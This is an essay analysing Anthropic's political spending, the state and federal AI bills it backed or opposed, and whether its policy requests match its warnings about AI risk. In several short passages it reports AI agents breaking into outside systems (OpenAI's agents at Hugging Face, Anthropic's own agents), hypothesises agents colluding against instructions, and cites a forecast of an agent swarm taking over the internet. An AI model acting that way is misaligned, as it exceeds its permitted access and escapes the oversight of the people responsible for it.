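The New York Post article reported that some lawmakers saw Anthropic's spending as a power grab that used safety concerns to shut out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat who researches technology policy, told the paper, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Whether that is true of Anthropic depends on what its preferred laws require and whom they cover, not on how much it spends.

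Another objection applies even if all of those laws are good. Anthropic says the companies building AI should not be left to govern it alone, but it has spent money to help decide which proposals get attention, and its chief executive has spent his own to help decide who sits in Congress. Most citizens and safety researchers cannot do the same. If Anthropic's interests later diverge from the public's, for example over how strictly to enforce a federal law, the company will still have its lobbyists and the gratitude of politicians.

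Anthropic answered in February that its opponents were already spending heavily. That was true, since Leading the Future planned to spend more than six times Anthropic's first gift. If Anthropic, the only company willing to fund the other side, had stayed out, legislators would have heard mainly from companies that wanted state laws removed.

The answer became weaker as the year went on. Public First raised over $80 million and, by Stan's figures, spent nearly twice as much on Bores as Leading the Future did. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, another advocacy group, told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". With Public First's funding, that was plainly no longer true.

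Anthropic still spends far less on lobbying than Meta and Google, but it faces less opposition than their totals suggest. Meta's lobbyists also work on children's safety, privacy and energy, and nobody outside the company knows how much of its $26.3 million went toward lobbying on AI rules. Anthropic spends more on lobbying than OpenAI, the competitor whose interests are closest to its own.

Being outspent also explains why a company would want to buy influence more than it justifies doing so. The better defence of the gifts is that Anthropic announced them and named the policies they were meant to support, so the public can hold the company to those policies. In February it said publicly that it opposed preemption without stronger safeguards, so critics could see in October how far its own draft bill fell short of that position.

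## Do the laws Anthropic backs favour Anthropic?

Sacks and the other critics who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture draw on a long debate in economics about why a company would ask the government to regulate it. The economists' answers let readers judge the accusation by what the bills would do, without guessing at Anthropic's motives.

### Why a company might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He thought established companies prefer rules that keep newcomers out over money from the government, because new companies would arrive to share the money.

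One of Stigler's examples was the American railways, which used state rules against trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Economists now associate the idea of "regulatory capture" with Stigler, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in the article.

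A company can also profit from regulation without driving anyone out. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that raising competitors' costs may be enough. A mandatory product standard, for example, may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the leading company. The leader can gain even if the rule raises its own costs, as long as its price rises by more than its average cost. Suppose a rule adds $5 to small competitors' cost of serving each customer and $1 to the leader's. If the market price then rises by $2, the leader earns an extra dollar per customer. So a company that accepts a cost isn't necessarily acting against its own interests.

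AI safety laws would work a little differently, because a developer pays roughly the same for a safety framework or an outside audit whether it has a thousand customers or a million. The expense therefore has little direct effect on prices and matters more to a newcomer deciding whether to enter the market.

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained how such rules win public support. Baptists campaign for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want the same laws because their legal competitors have to close. If Yandle was right, a campaigner's sincerity doesn't show who gains from a law. Anthropic could be both Baptist and bootlegger, fearing AI catastrophes and standing to profit from rules against them.

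These theories mostly concern companies that want strict rules. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. This definition includes cases where a company successfully lobbies to weaken the rules that bind it.

In early 2024 Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Interviewees in only three sessions discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two interviewees doubted that this was happening. One said that developers had not yet turned their models into successful products. That is no longer true, since Anthropic now has tens of thousands of start-ups as customers. The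 other said that "billion-dollar training runs" made regulatory barriers irrelevant, presumably because the expense already kept most newcomers out. It will keep out fewer if powerful models get cheaper to train, as Anthropic expects.

Anthropic therefore faces two charges, that it wants to keep competitors out and that it wants to weaken the rules it must follow itself. Its backing of a strict law may be evidence for the first charge but against the second.

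### Four tests

Four questions help to decide whether a law keeps competitors out:

- Who bears the cost? The charge is stronger if smaller or newer companies would struggle to pay, and weaker if Anthropic pays as much as anyone.
- Who is exempt? An exemption for companies that could grow into competitors counts against the charge. An exemption that covers only companies too small to matter proves little.
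- Do rivals of Anthropic's size support the law? If it protects established developers from newcomers, OpenAI and Google should want it too.
- Does Anthropic back rules that would hurt it? A company using regulation for profit should reject costs that bring no advantage over its competitors.

An exemption for small companies is weaker evidence than it seems that an AI law doesn't favour large developers. Stigler observed that small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. When the United States limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8 percent. The quotas still protected the industry as a whole. Legislators may likewise exempt start-ups from an AI law to get it passed, even if the law mainly helps large developers.

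### A start-up with $50 million in revenue

Suppose a start-up earns $50 million a year and trains a model with 10²⁵ operations. None of the four main texts would cover it.

| Bill or proposal | Thresholds | Would it cover the start-up? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | No |
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | No |
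| June 2026 framework | More than 10²⁵ operations, and either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research and development | No |
| Leaked draft | More than 10²⁵ operations, with two tiers and a revenue test of $500 million | No, but only just |

The start-up's model was trained with a tenth of the computing power needed to fall under the California bills. Anthropic's two federal proposals don't cover it either, because they apply only above a computing threshold that the model exactly meets. If the next model is slightly larger, the framework will still exempt the start-up because of its low revenue, unless it spends more than $1 billion a year on research. The leaked draft might put the start-up in the lower tier. That tier's duties are unclear, but the draft's heaviest duties fall on the biggest developers.

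Now suppose the start-up trains a model just above 10²⁶ operations and spends $150 million on computing power. SB 53 would require it to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, without the civil penalties that large developers face. SB 1047, the bill that Anthropic supported least warmly, would have been the hardest on this start-up. It had no exemption for low revenue, so it would have imposed the full set of duties, including yearly audits.

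If investors gave the start-up enough money to spend $1.1 billion a year on research, Anthropic's framework would cover it even though it still earned only $50 million. It would have to publish risk reports, hire an independent evaluator and run a full security programme. This makes sense for safety, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its sales. But a company with that much money is also a competitor that Anthropic has reason to fear.

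Even so, the paperwork would probably not stop a newcomer. If compliance cost $20 million a year, which is only a guess, that would be less than 2 percent of its research budget. The power to block a model would worry investors more, because a newcomer with a single model could lose its whole business for as long as an order lasted, while Anthropic would have other models to sell.

### How strict laws could help Anthropic

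Reason magazine made the general case against Anthropic in June 2025, when Amodei opposed the moratorium and asked for a federal transparency standard. It argued that the public should be suspicious whenever the head of an established company asks for more regulation, because such rules keep new companies out of the market, protect the profits of existing ones and give them less reason to innovate. It concluded that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got his way.

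Amodei wanted developers of the most capable models to publish their safety policies. It is fair to suspect that this would favour Anthropic, but Reason named no competitor that the proposal would shut out and no cost large enough to do so. Reason quoted Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute against Amodei, but Mittelsteadt also favoured a national law of that kind. He was worried about fifty state versions, which would burden Anthropic as well.

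Critics have a better argument when they point to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The stronger liability for misuse that Anthropic sought in 2024 threatened those developers more than Anthropic, which keeps its models on its own systems.

The June 2026 framework would create a similar imbalance. An evaluator would judge each model as deployed, including its active safeguards, and users can remove many safeguards from an open-weight model. The same model might therefore pass on Anthropic's servers and fail as a download. In extreme cases, an agency could order a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. Anthropic could comply within hours, as it did with Fable 5, but an open-weight developer could not recall copies that users had already downloaded. A cautious open-weight developer might decide not to publish its best models.

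This fits Salop and Scheffman's description of a standard that costs the leading company little and its rivals a great deal. Whether it is capture under Wei and colleagues' definition depends on how dangerous downloadable models are. If one could help someone start an epidemic, the public would benefit from stricter rules for models that nobody can withdraw, and Anthropic's advantage would be a side effect. If the danger is small, the public would lose cheap and adaptable models for little in return.

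One clause in the framework protects Anthropic's business more directly. Anthropic wants developers to watch for distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. It also wants official channels through which developers can report these attacks to the government and each other. The clause has a safety purpose, because a copy might lack the original's safeguards, but it would also help established developers defend themselves against cheaper imitators.

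Anthropic could also benefit from rules based on its own practice. Yandle mentioned the weavers of medieval London, who obtained a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the kingdom to match London's dimensions. They could work as before, while weavers elsewhere had to change their looms. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought large technology companies might similarly turn their existing practices into law so that competitors had to meet the same standard.

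Anthropic has acknowledged that SB 53 resembles existing practice. But eleven other companies had adopted similar safety frameworks, so the law gave Anthropic little advantage over them. The Massachusetts proposal would give it a larger advantage if competitors had less experience giving evaluators access to their models.

Existing practice is also a natural starting point for legislators, because it shows what companies can manage. The medieval comparison works only if a rule has no purpose beyond matching the leader, and a requirement to test whether models could help someone make biological weapons has an obvious safety purpose.

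Finally, Anthropic sells its products partly on its reputation for safety. Supporting a law can strengthen that reputation even if the law never passes, and an outside evaluation could confirm it to a bank or hospital choosing between models. One of the interviewees said that large companies may back regulation for political advantage when their competitors are doing something unpopular. This gives Anthropic a selfish reason to support good laws as well as bad ones. Its public endorsements are therefore weaker evidence of its priorities than what it asks for in private, though this doesn't make the laws harmful.

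### The evidence against a plan to keep competitors out

SB 53, the final RAISE Act and SB 315, all of which Anthropic has supported, reserve their main duties for large developers like Anthropic. Anthropic has raised its proposed revenue threshold from about $100 million in July 2025 to $500 million in June 2026. A company trying to burden its challengers would more likely have lowered it. The framework's lower computing threshold would extend the rules to more companies, but only those that also meet the revenue or spending test.

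Other large developers mostly did not want the rules that supposedly protected them. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The main technology trade groups wanted to weaken or defeat that bill. OpenAI and Google also opposed the outside evaluations in Massachusetts. If these laws protected every established developer from new competitors, those companies were campaigning against their own interests.

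A law could still help Anthropic against OpenAI and Google in particular. If Anthropic already did most of what the law required and they didn't, they would oppose it for that reason. Their opposition is therefore strong evidence that the laws don't protect the biggest companies as a group, but only weak evidence that they don't favour Anthropic. SB 53 takes too little work to comply with to give Anthropic this advantage, since xAI complied by publishing a short, general framework. The Massachusetts bill plausibly could, because evaluators would spend time inside each company at least three times a year.

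OpenAI supported the final RAISE Act and SB 315, so the test is less clear for those laws, because established companies might all support a barrier to newcomers. But both laws exempt small companies from most duties, and a newcomer big enough to need the yearly audit in Illinois would have little trouble paying for it.

Critics have interests too. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some accusations of capture and listed Andreessen Horowitz among the companies making them. The firm invests in AI start-ups and has spent heavily to oppose state AI laws. It therefore has a reason to describe any rule as a threat to small companies, though that doesn't make the accusation false.

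Anthropic's support for regulation may also have damaged its relations with the administration. It kept supporting state laws after it had reason to know that its lobbying against the moratorium had annoyed White House officials. In June 2026 the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its best models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) described that month's measures as part of an "unprecedented expansion of federal oversight". No public evidence shows that officials chose Anthropic because of its position on state laws, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole loss to its advocacy. Still, supporting state laws risked angering the government, and SB 53 offered few commercial benefits to offset that risk.

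The Illinois liability shield, SB 3444, is better evidence, because Anthropic opposed a bill that would probably have protected it too. Supporting the Massachusetts evaluations could also hurt Anthropic, since an evaluator could publish a damaging report about its models. Neither position has harmed the company much so far, because Massachusetts has not enacted its bill and nobody has brought a catastrophe claim.

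### Weakening the rules that bind Anthropic

The evidence for the second charge is firmer. In July 2024 Anthropic asked California to amend SB 1047 by dropping the proposed regulator and most enforcement before harm occurs, and by narrowing the protection for whistleblowers. These changes would have reduced the state's power over Anthropic. Legislators accepted several of them, and Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) credited the company with helping to influence the revisions.

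The same requests count against the first charge because, except on liability, they would have made the law cheaper for every other developer too. Anthropic wanted less supervision before a disaster, which suited all developers, but it also wanted stronger liability after one, which suited closed developers better than open ones. Its requests on SB 1047 therefore give some support to both charges.

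Asking for a weaker rule is not regulatory capture if the stricter rule would have been bad. Anthropic's argument that nobody yet knew which precautions worked was fair in 2024. It is a weaker justification for the whistleblower request, because an employee can warn the attorney general about a dangerous model without the state having to choose a testing method.

Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal was also undemanding. CSIS compared it with six state bills, a European code and a set of international commitments, and found it was one of the two lightest. It was the only one of the nine without security measures, which surprised CSIS given how valuable a model's weights are. CSIS added that a company may prefer light rules because they leave room for its own methods, rather than because it wants to do less for safety. Anthropic added detailed security duties to its framework the following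 year, which supports that more generous explanation.

The leaked draft of October 2026 is harder to excuse. It would have let evaluators certify themselves, required the government to get a court order to block a model, and taken away states' power to do more. Each provision would have made a dispute with regulators less threatening to Anthropic. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quoted, thought Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than it feared the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. Its fear of enforcement was understandable after the Fable 5 order.

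Amodei later played down the draft as incomplete. At the time, a spokesperson said that it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" and that Congress should act on them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Yet the draft was weaker than the framework on blocking power. Wei and colleagues noted that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private, and Anthropic fitted that pattern here.

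| Case | Evidence of keeping competitors out | Evidence of weakening its own rules |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Some, because stronger liability would have hurt open-weight developers most | Strong |
| 2025 moratorium | Little, since most laws that worried start-ups did not concern frontier models | None; Anthropic opposed relief from state rules |
| SB 53 | Little; the law follows common practice and costs little | Little; Anthropic endorsed a light law, but its part in the late cuts is unclear |
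| RAISE Act | Little | Some; Clark criticised the stricter version |
| SB 3444 | Little | None; Anthropic rejected a shield that would probably have covered it |
| SB 315 | Little; OpenAI supported it, but the audits are affordable for large developers | None; Anthropic accepted audits |
| Massachusetts evaluations | Some, because they resemble Anthropic's own practice | None |
| June 2026 framework | Some, through its effects on open-weight developers and well-funded newcomers | Little; it is stricter than any state law in force |
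| Leaked draft | Some, if it shifts the burden towards mid-sized companies | Strong |

Wei and colleagues' definition of capture also requires a result. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and no member of Congress has introduced the leaked draft. The existing frontier laws are SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and there is little evidence that Anthropic made any of them worse for the public. Clark's criticism of the first version of the RAISE Act may have helped its opponents, but the governor proposed the changes that weakened the bill.

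Whether the leaked draft favours Anthropic depends on what it is compared with. A developer with $1 billion in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall below the computing threshold of the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill, but under Anthropic's draft it would probably need an outside evaluation every 180 days. A company with $10 billion in revenue and enough spending to reach the FRONTIER Act's top tier would benefit from the draft, because its evaluators would be self-certified instead of licensed and it could keep selling a disputed model until a judge ruled. The draft would therefore be stricter for some growing companies and more lenient for the largest ones, although the lower threshold has a safety purpose and self-certified evaluators would probably be cheap.

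## Do the policy requests match the warnings about risk?

In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. That month Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which lets California fine a developer at most $1 million for ignoring its own safety plan. Safety advocates who share Amodei's fears ask why he wanted so little from the law. Some sceptics suspect he does not mean what he says about the danger.

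### What Anthropic warned of and what it asked for

In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. He made one of his earliest and strictest requests there, that new models pass safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders, and he compared the models to cars and aeroplanes. A year later Anthropic asked California to remove from SB 1047 most of the enforcement that would apply before harm occurred. Its view of the danger had hardly changed, since it told Newsom that serious misuse might be possible in one to three years.

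In January 2026, less than four weeks after SB 53 took effect, Amodei published a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). But on safety law he repeated the previous year's request, saying that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

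Anthropic then began warning about the speed of AI development. On 4 June it published *When AI builds itself*, a report on how far AI had begun to automate its own improvement. By then Claude was responsible for more than 80 percent of the company's code contributions, according to Quartz (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic saw a risk of people losing control of such fast-improving systems and wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause". In the framework it released on 10 June, Anthropic listed automated research among the dangers to test for but did not propose a limit on the pace of that research.

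In July Amodei was among more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies who asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary (Fortune (2026)). By September he thought a slowdown was necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was now advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He wrote that a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months and could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

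| Date and occasion | Warning | Request at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, Senate testimony | Wider access to biological weapons in two to three years | Safety tests before release, some by outsiders |
| July–August 2024, letters on SB 1047 | Serious misuse possible in perhaps one to three years | Published safety frameworks, and liability after harm |
| 2025, interviews and essays | 25 percent chance of AI going very badly | Transparency laws |
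| January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Civilisation-level damage | Transparency laws as a start |
| June 2026, *When AI builds itself* | Loss of control as AI speeds up its own development | An option to slow down; in the framework, outside evaluations and blocking power |
| September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | A swarm of agents able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | Evaluators inside companies, and coordinated limits on the pace of progress |
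| November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Danger from full recursive self-improvement | Power to block internal training as well as releases, and waiting periods |

Anthropic's requests became milder after 2023, stayed mild through January 2026, and then became stricter three times in six months, so they did not grow steadily with the warnings. The table leaves out the draft bill that Anthropic was showing to congressional offices that autumn, which was weaker than its June framework.

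Someone can take the danger seriously and still make a mild request, because a strict bill that fails protects nobody. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 25 percent. A strict law would cut it by 5 percentage points but has a 5 percent chance of passing, so asking for it reduces the risk by 0.25 points on average. A weak law would cut it by only 0.5 points but has a 60 percent chance of passing, for an average reduction of 0.3 points. Anyone who thought the real odds were roughly like this could sincerely fear a catastrophe and still ask for SB 53.

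Preemption changes the calculation. If the states, left alone, have a one-in-ten chance of passing rules as good as the strict law, that chance is worth half a point. A weak federal law that overrides the states would gain half a point but lose that chance, leaving the public no safer. If the states' chances are better than one in ten, the public ends up worse off. SB 53 did not stop other states from doing more, so the defence is much stronger for Anthropic's support of SB 53 than for its draft federal bill.

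### Testing Anthropic against its forecasts of August 2024

In his August 2024 letter to Newsom, Amodei expected the potential for serious misuse of AI in as little as one to three years, or between August 2025 and August 2027. He also thought that prescriptive rules, like those for aircraft and cars, might make more sense once companies knew more about which precautions worked, in as little as two to three years, a period that began in August 2026.

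The forecast about misuse has held up well for hacking. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, 20 months after the letter, and the Treasury Secretary treated the model as a danger to banks. The public evidence is less clear for biological weapons, but in May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make them.

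By mid-2025, Anthropic was tightening its own precautions against a danger while asking lawmakers only to make companies describe theirs. In his letter, Amodei had recommended more for the years before prescriptive rules, including "harder incentives" such as stronger liability. Anthropic's July 2025 transparency proposal contained no such incentives, so on this point its requests fell short of its own interim plan as well as what its critics wanted.

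The June 2026 framework came 22 months after the letter, two months before the earliest date Amodei had given for prescriptive rules. It went well beyond transparency, so on this evidence Anthropic was on schedule or slightly ahead.

The draft that leaked in October suggests that the requests do not match the warnings. It was last edited 25 months after the letter, when the window for prescriptive rules had opened, yet it would have let evaluators certify themselves and given no agency the power to set standards for them. It also came about two weeks after Amodei's warning about swarms. Suppose that in January 2027 an evaluator finds a company's unreleased agents working together against their instructions, and thinks the company's next model could build a harmful botnet by the summer. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent.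 A danger six months away might well not qualify, even though Amodei had described exactly that danger.

Amodei's principles of 30 November fit that case much better. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models, and the government could block internal training and use as well as releases if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He also suggested a waiting period during which a significantly more capable model could not help to improve future ones (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The principles are only an outline so far, but if Anthropic now supports bills along these lines, it will have moved to prescriptive rules early in the period it forecast.

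However, in the letter Amodei tied prescriptive rules to better-established practices as well as to a date. Anthropic asked for stricter rules mainly because the danger had arrived, even though by its own account independent evaluation was still immature in June 2026.

### Has the price of preemption been constant?

Anthropic's statements don't support Cimino's claim that since 2024 the company had accepted preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. The conditions it set for accepting preemption changed from year to year.

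| Date | What Anthropic wanted from a federal law that overrode state laws |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Not stated; Amodei told Newsom that Congress was in theory the better place to act but would probably be too slow |
| October 2024 | Published safety frameworks, a way to check them, and incentives to make them effective |
| June 2025 | A national transparency standard |
| October 2025 | A uniform federal approach, with no detailed minimum |
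| February 2026 | "Stronger safeguards", in the words of the aims it endorsed when it funded Public First Action |
| June 2026 | Rules at least as strong as the strongest in its own framework |
| October 2026, leaked draft | Outside evaluations by self-certified evaluators, and blocking through a court |
| December 2026 | Federal law should mainly be a floor, which states may exceed |

Cimino's description fits February to September 2026, but not June 2025, when Amodei asked only for disclosure. No state had a frontier safety law in force that month, so even a transparency standard would arguably have been stronger than the rules it displaced. But New York's legislature was passing a much stricter bill at the time. Anthropic had also written eight months earlier that transparency alone did not guarantee robust policies, so it can hardly have considered a transparency law very strong.

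Anthropic has never publicly accepted preemption with no federal rules in return. In the December statement that 凤凰网 translated, Amodei said Anthropic had put considerable resources into fighting several attempts at federal preemption. He also said the company had been keen to write the October text because, for the first time, federal legislation had a chance of being more than pure preemption. This defence is more accurate than Cimino's. It also helps to explain why Anthropic offered too much, since the draft compared well with the 2025 moratorium but poorly with the FRONTIER Act.

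### Rules written too early

Anthropic explains its mild early requests by saying that nobody knew enough to write good rules. If that was the reason, its requests should have become stricter as the evidence improved, and it should have been cautious only about rules that depended on that evidence.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that when Anthropic's own safety policy set a rigid list of requirements for future models, a very likely result was that minor requirements took up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. The figure looks more like an illustration than a measurement, but the problem is real. A company can rewrite its own policy, but a legislature may take years to correct a statute.

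The June 2026 framework fits this explanation, because Anthropic asked for stricter rules after Mythos made one of the risks much easier to demonstrate. The milder requests of 2024 also fit, even though Amodei had asked for mandatory testing in 2023, when the science was even less developed. Anthropic published its first safety policy two months after he testified, and may have learned from using it that such rules are hard to write.

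Some of Anthropic's other requests don't match its warnings about risk, such as the narrower whistleblower protection it wanted in SB 1047. The October draft is a bigger mismatch. Amodei had told Newsom that the best answer to fast technical change was a "very adaptable" framework, but only Congress could have strengthened the draft's rules.

### Asking for what could pass

In December, Amodei gave more weight to politics. He said Anthropic had concluded in 2024 that SB 1047 would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral on it, and that all of them hated the bill far more than most legislation. (He did not count Anthropic, which then had about 500 employees, as a large company.) He talked to the other companies about their objections and tried to soften their opposition. By his account this nearly worked, but they decided the amended bill was still too strict,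 and Anthropic was unwilling to concede more. He also said one investor had made extreme, mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

A company following this strategy should ask for slightly more than current politics allow, and for more when the politics improve. Much of Anthropic's record fits this pattern. It supported a transparency law in California (SB 53), then yearly audits in Illinois, then frequent evaluations in Massachusetts. Amodei said the company had told people at the time that SB 53 was only a beginning. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry, which is consistent with Amodei's account of the compromises behind it. The November principles came four weeks after Democrats won Congress, when stricter laws had become more plausible.

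Amodei went further and argued that safety advocates had damaged their own cause by pushing a bill that was too strong and making it a partisan fight on social media. He said they had unintentionally helped create the lasting anti-regulation coalition that dominated 2025 and 2026. This is hard to test. The investors behind Leading the Future had money at stake whatever advocates posted about SB 1047, and the coalition also fought much milder bills. But the veto did show that a strict bill could pass both chambers in California and still not become law.

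The strategy does not explain the autumn of 2026 well. In June Anthropic set a condition for preemption that no bill in Congress met, which a company willing to take whatever can pass would not do. By October it was offering lawmakers weaker blocking rules than the FRONTIER Act's. Amodei said Anthropic was not trying to pass the October text, so he can't defend its weak terms as necessary to pass it, even if the FRONTIER Act was stuck in committee.

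It is also unclear how much has become possible since the election. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation Congress passed, and that a bipartisan approach was possible but unlikely.

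### Fear of misused state power

Anthropic has worried about officials' discretion since 2024, when it warned that California's proposed regulator might make politically motivated decisions. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI would soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He wanted any blocking power limited to four named risks and protected against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

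If this fear explains Anthropic's behaviour, the company should accept heavy duties for itself but resist giving officials broad discretion, and resist harder after the government has used its power badly. The order against Fable 5 provides a rough test. Anthropic's framework, published two days before the order, included an option to let an agency restrict a model directly. In the draft the company wrote after the order, only a court could do so. The timing fits the explanation, although the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic when the company wrote the framework.

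The preemption clauses contradict this explanation. A company afraid of the federal executive would want the states to keep their powers as a counterweight. The draft would have taken those powers away and made the Commerce Department, which had issued the Fable 5 order, the only regulator that could ask a court to stop a model. The November principles also fit the explanation poorly, since Amodei proposed to let the government block training inside companies. He tried to reconcile that proposal with concern about executive power by asking for a well-defined administrative process, without secret or arbitrary decisions.

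Anthropic also does not avoid working with the government. The Council on Foreign Relations, which described the company's relationship with the national security establishment as "seemingly tortured", noted reports that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working with the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. Anthropic seems to object much more to unpredictable orders than to government power itself.

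### Commercial interest

A company guided by profit should ask for rules that cost it little, and for more lenient ones as it has more to lose. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had a lot to lose. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company was winning the AI race, preparing to go public and talking of a $30 trillion market.

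The October draft fits this explanation best. It would have let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the developers they judged, which would have suited Anthropic. Immature science and fear of officials don't fully explain that choice. A government that licensed evaluators might abuse that power, but an independent body could have set the standards instead. The clearest evidence against this explanation is Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444, an Illinois liability shield that would probably have covered the company.

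Anthropic has also delayed some of its own work without a law requiring it. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused some of its training after its agents broke into outside systems. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on future models, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. These delays are hard to explain as profit-seeking in the short term. Over a longer period the motive is less clear, because a slowdown that binds everyone protects whoever is ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but a rival that is behind might read it as a way to keep the leaders ahead.

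Amodei conceded in December that Anthropic was not free of bias. He asked critics not to dismiss the company's views automatically, because it had learned from training and releasing models how rules work in practice and what perverse incentives they create. The request is reasonable when Anthropic explains what it has learned, as it did with its safety policy.

None of the four explanations fits the whole record. Immature science and political caution explain the 2024 requests about equally well. Political caution better explains the 2025 requests, because by then Anthropic was already applying tougher precautions to itself. Amodei in effect offered a fifth explanation, haste, for the October preemption clauses. Haste might explain an override that was too broad, but it is less likely to explain a detailed court procedure that Anthropic's staff, and later Amodei himself, defended on its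 merits.

### Critics who doubt the warnings

Some critics don't think Anthropic means its warnings as a guide to policy, so they see no conflict between the warnings and its policy requests. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that *When AI builds itself* was not "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. He also said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about how a slowdown would work, or about the criticism that it had overstated what its systems could do.

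Earlier in the year, Quartz read *The Adolescence of Technology* partly as a sales pitch in which a billionaire asked society to restrain a technology his company was racing to build. When the June framework came out, Axios's *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted more accusations that Anthropic was using frightening scenarios as marketing.

Amodei replies that people worry about AI because they correctly see that the risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them. Events since June have partly supported him. Musk and Altman responded favourably to the September essay, according to Karpf, and Anthropic delayed its own training, which a company that only wanted attention for its products would not need to do. The claim that AI will soon be able to take over the internet is still a forecast, and neither event shows that it is correct.

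### Critics who want more

Other critics accept the warnings but think the requests still fall short. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz found the January essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements and thought slightly better of Anthropic for it, though he also saw major problems. By October he was much harsher, writing that Anthropic seemed content with a compromise he would now reject "even if the terms were good", and that the terms were not good. He was judging the draft against what the company had said about the danger only weeks before.

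Karpf objected instead that Amodei should not decide how fast AI develops. He argued that his readers should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. In June, OpenAI made a similar point about companies in general, saying that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules. Amodei largely agrees. He wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single careless company could endanger everyone.

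Anthropic has explained why it continues to build systems it considers so dangerous. In June it argued that if one company paused alone, this would mainly change who led the field. It said several leading developers in more than one country would therefore have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. In his November essay, Amodei called a general pause infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the public would lose its benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

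If a careful company can't slow down alone without falling behind, it has good reason to ask governments for rules that bind every company, as Anthropic's published requests now do. Those rules should be strict rather than weak, because a careful company needs strict common rules more than its careless rivals do. Anthropic's two-month training delay is no substitute, because Anthropic can end it whenever a competitor gets too close.
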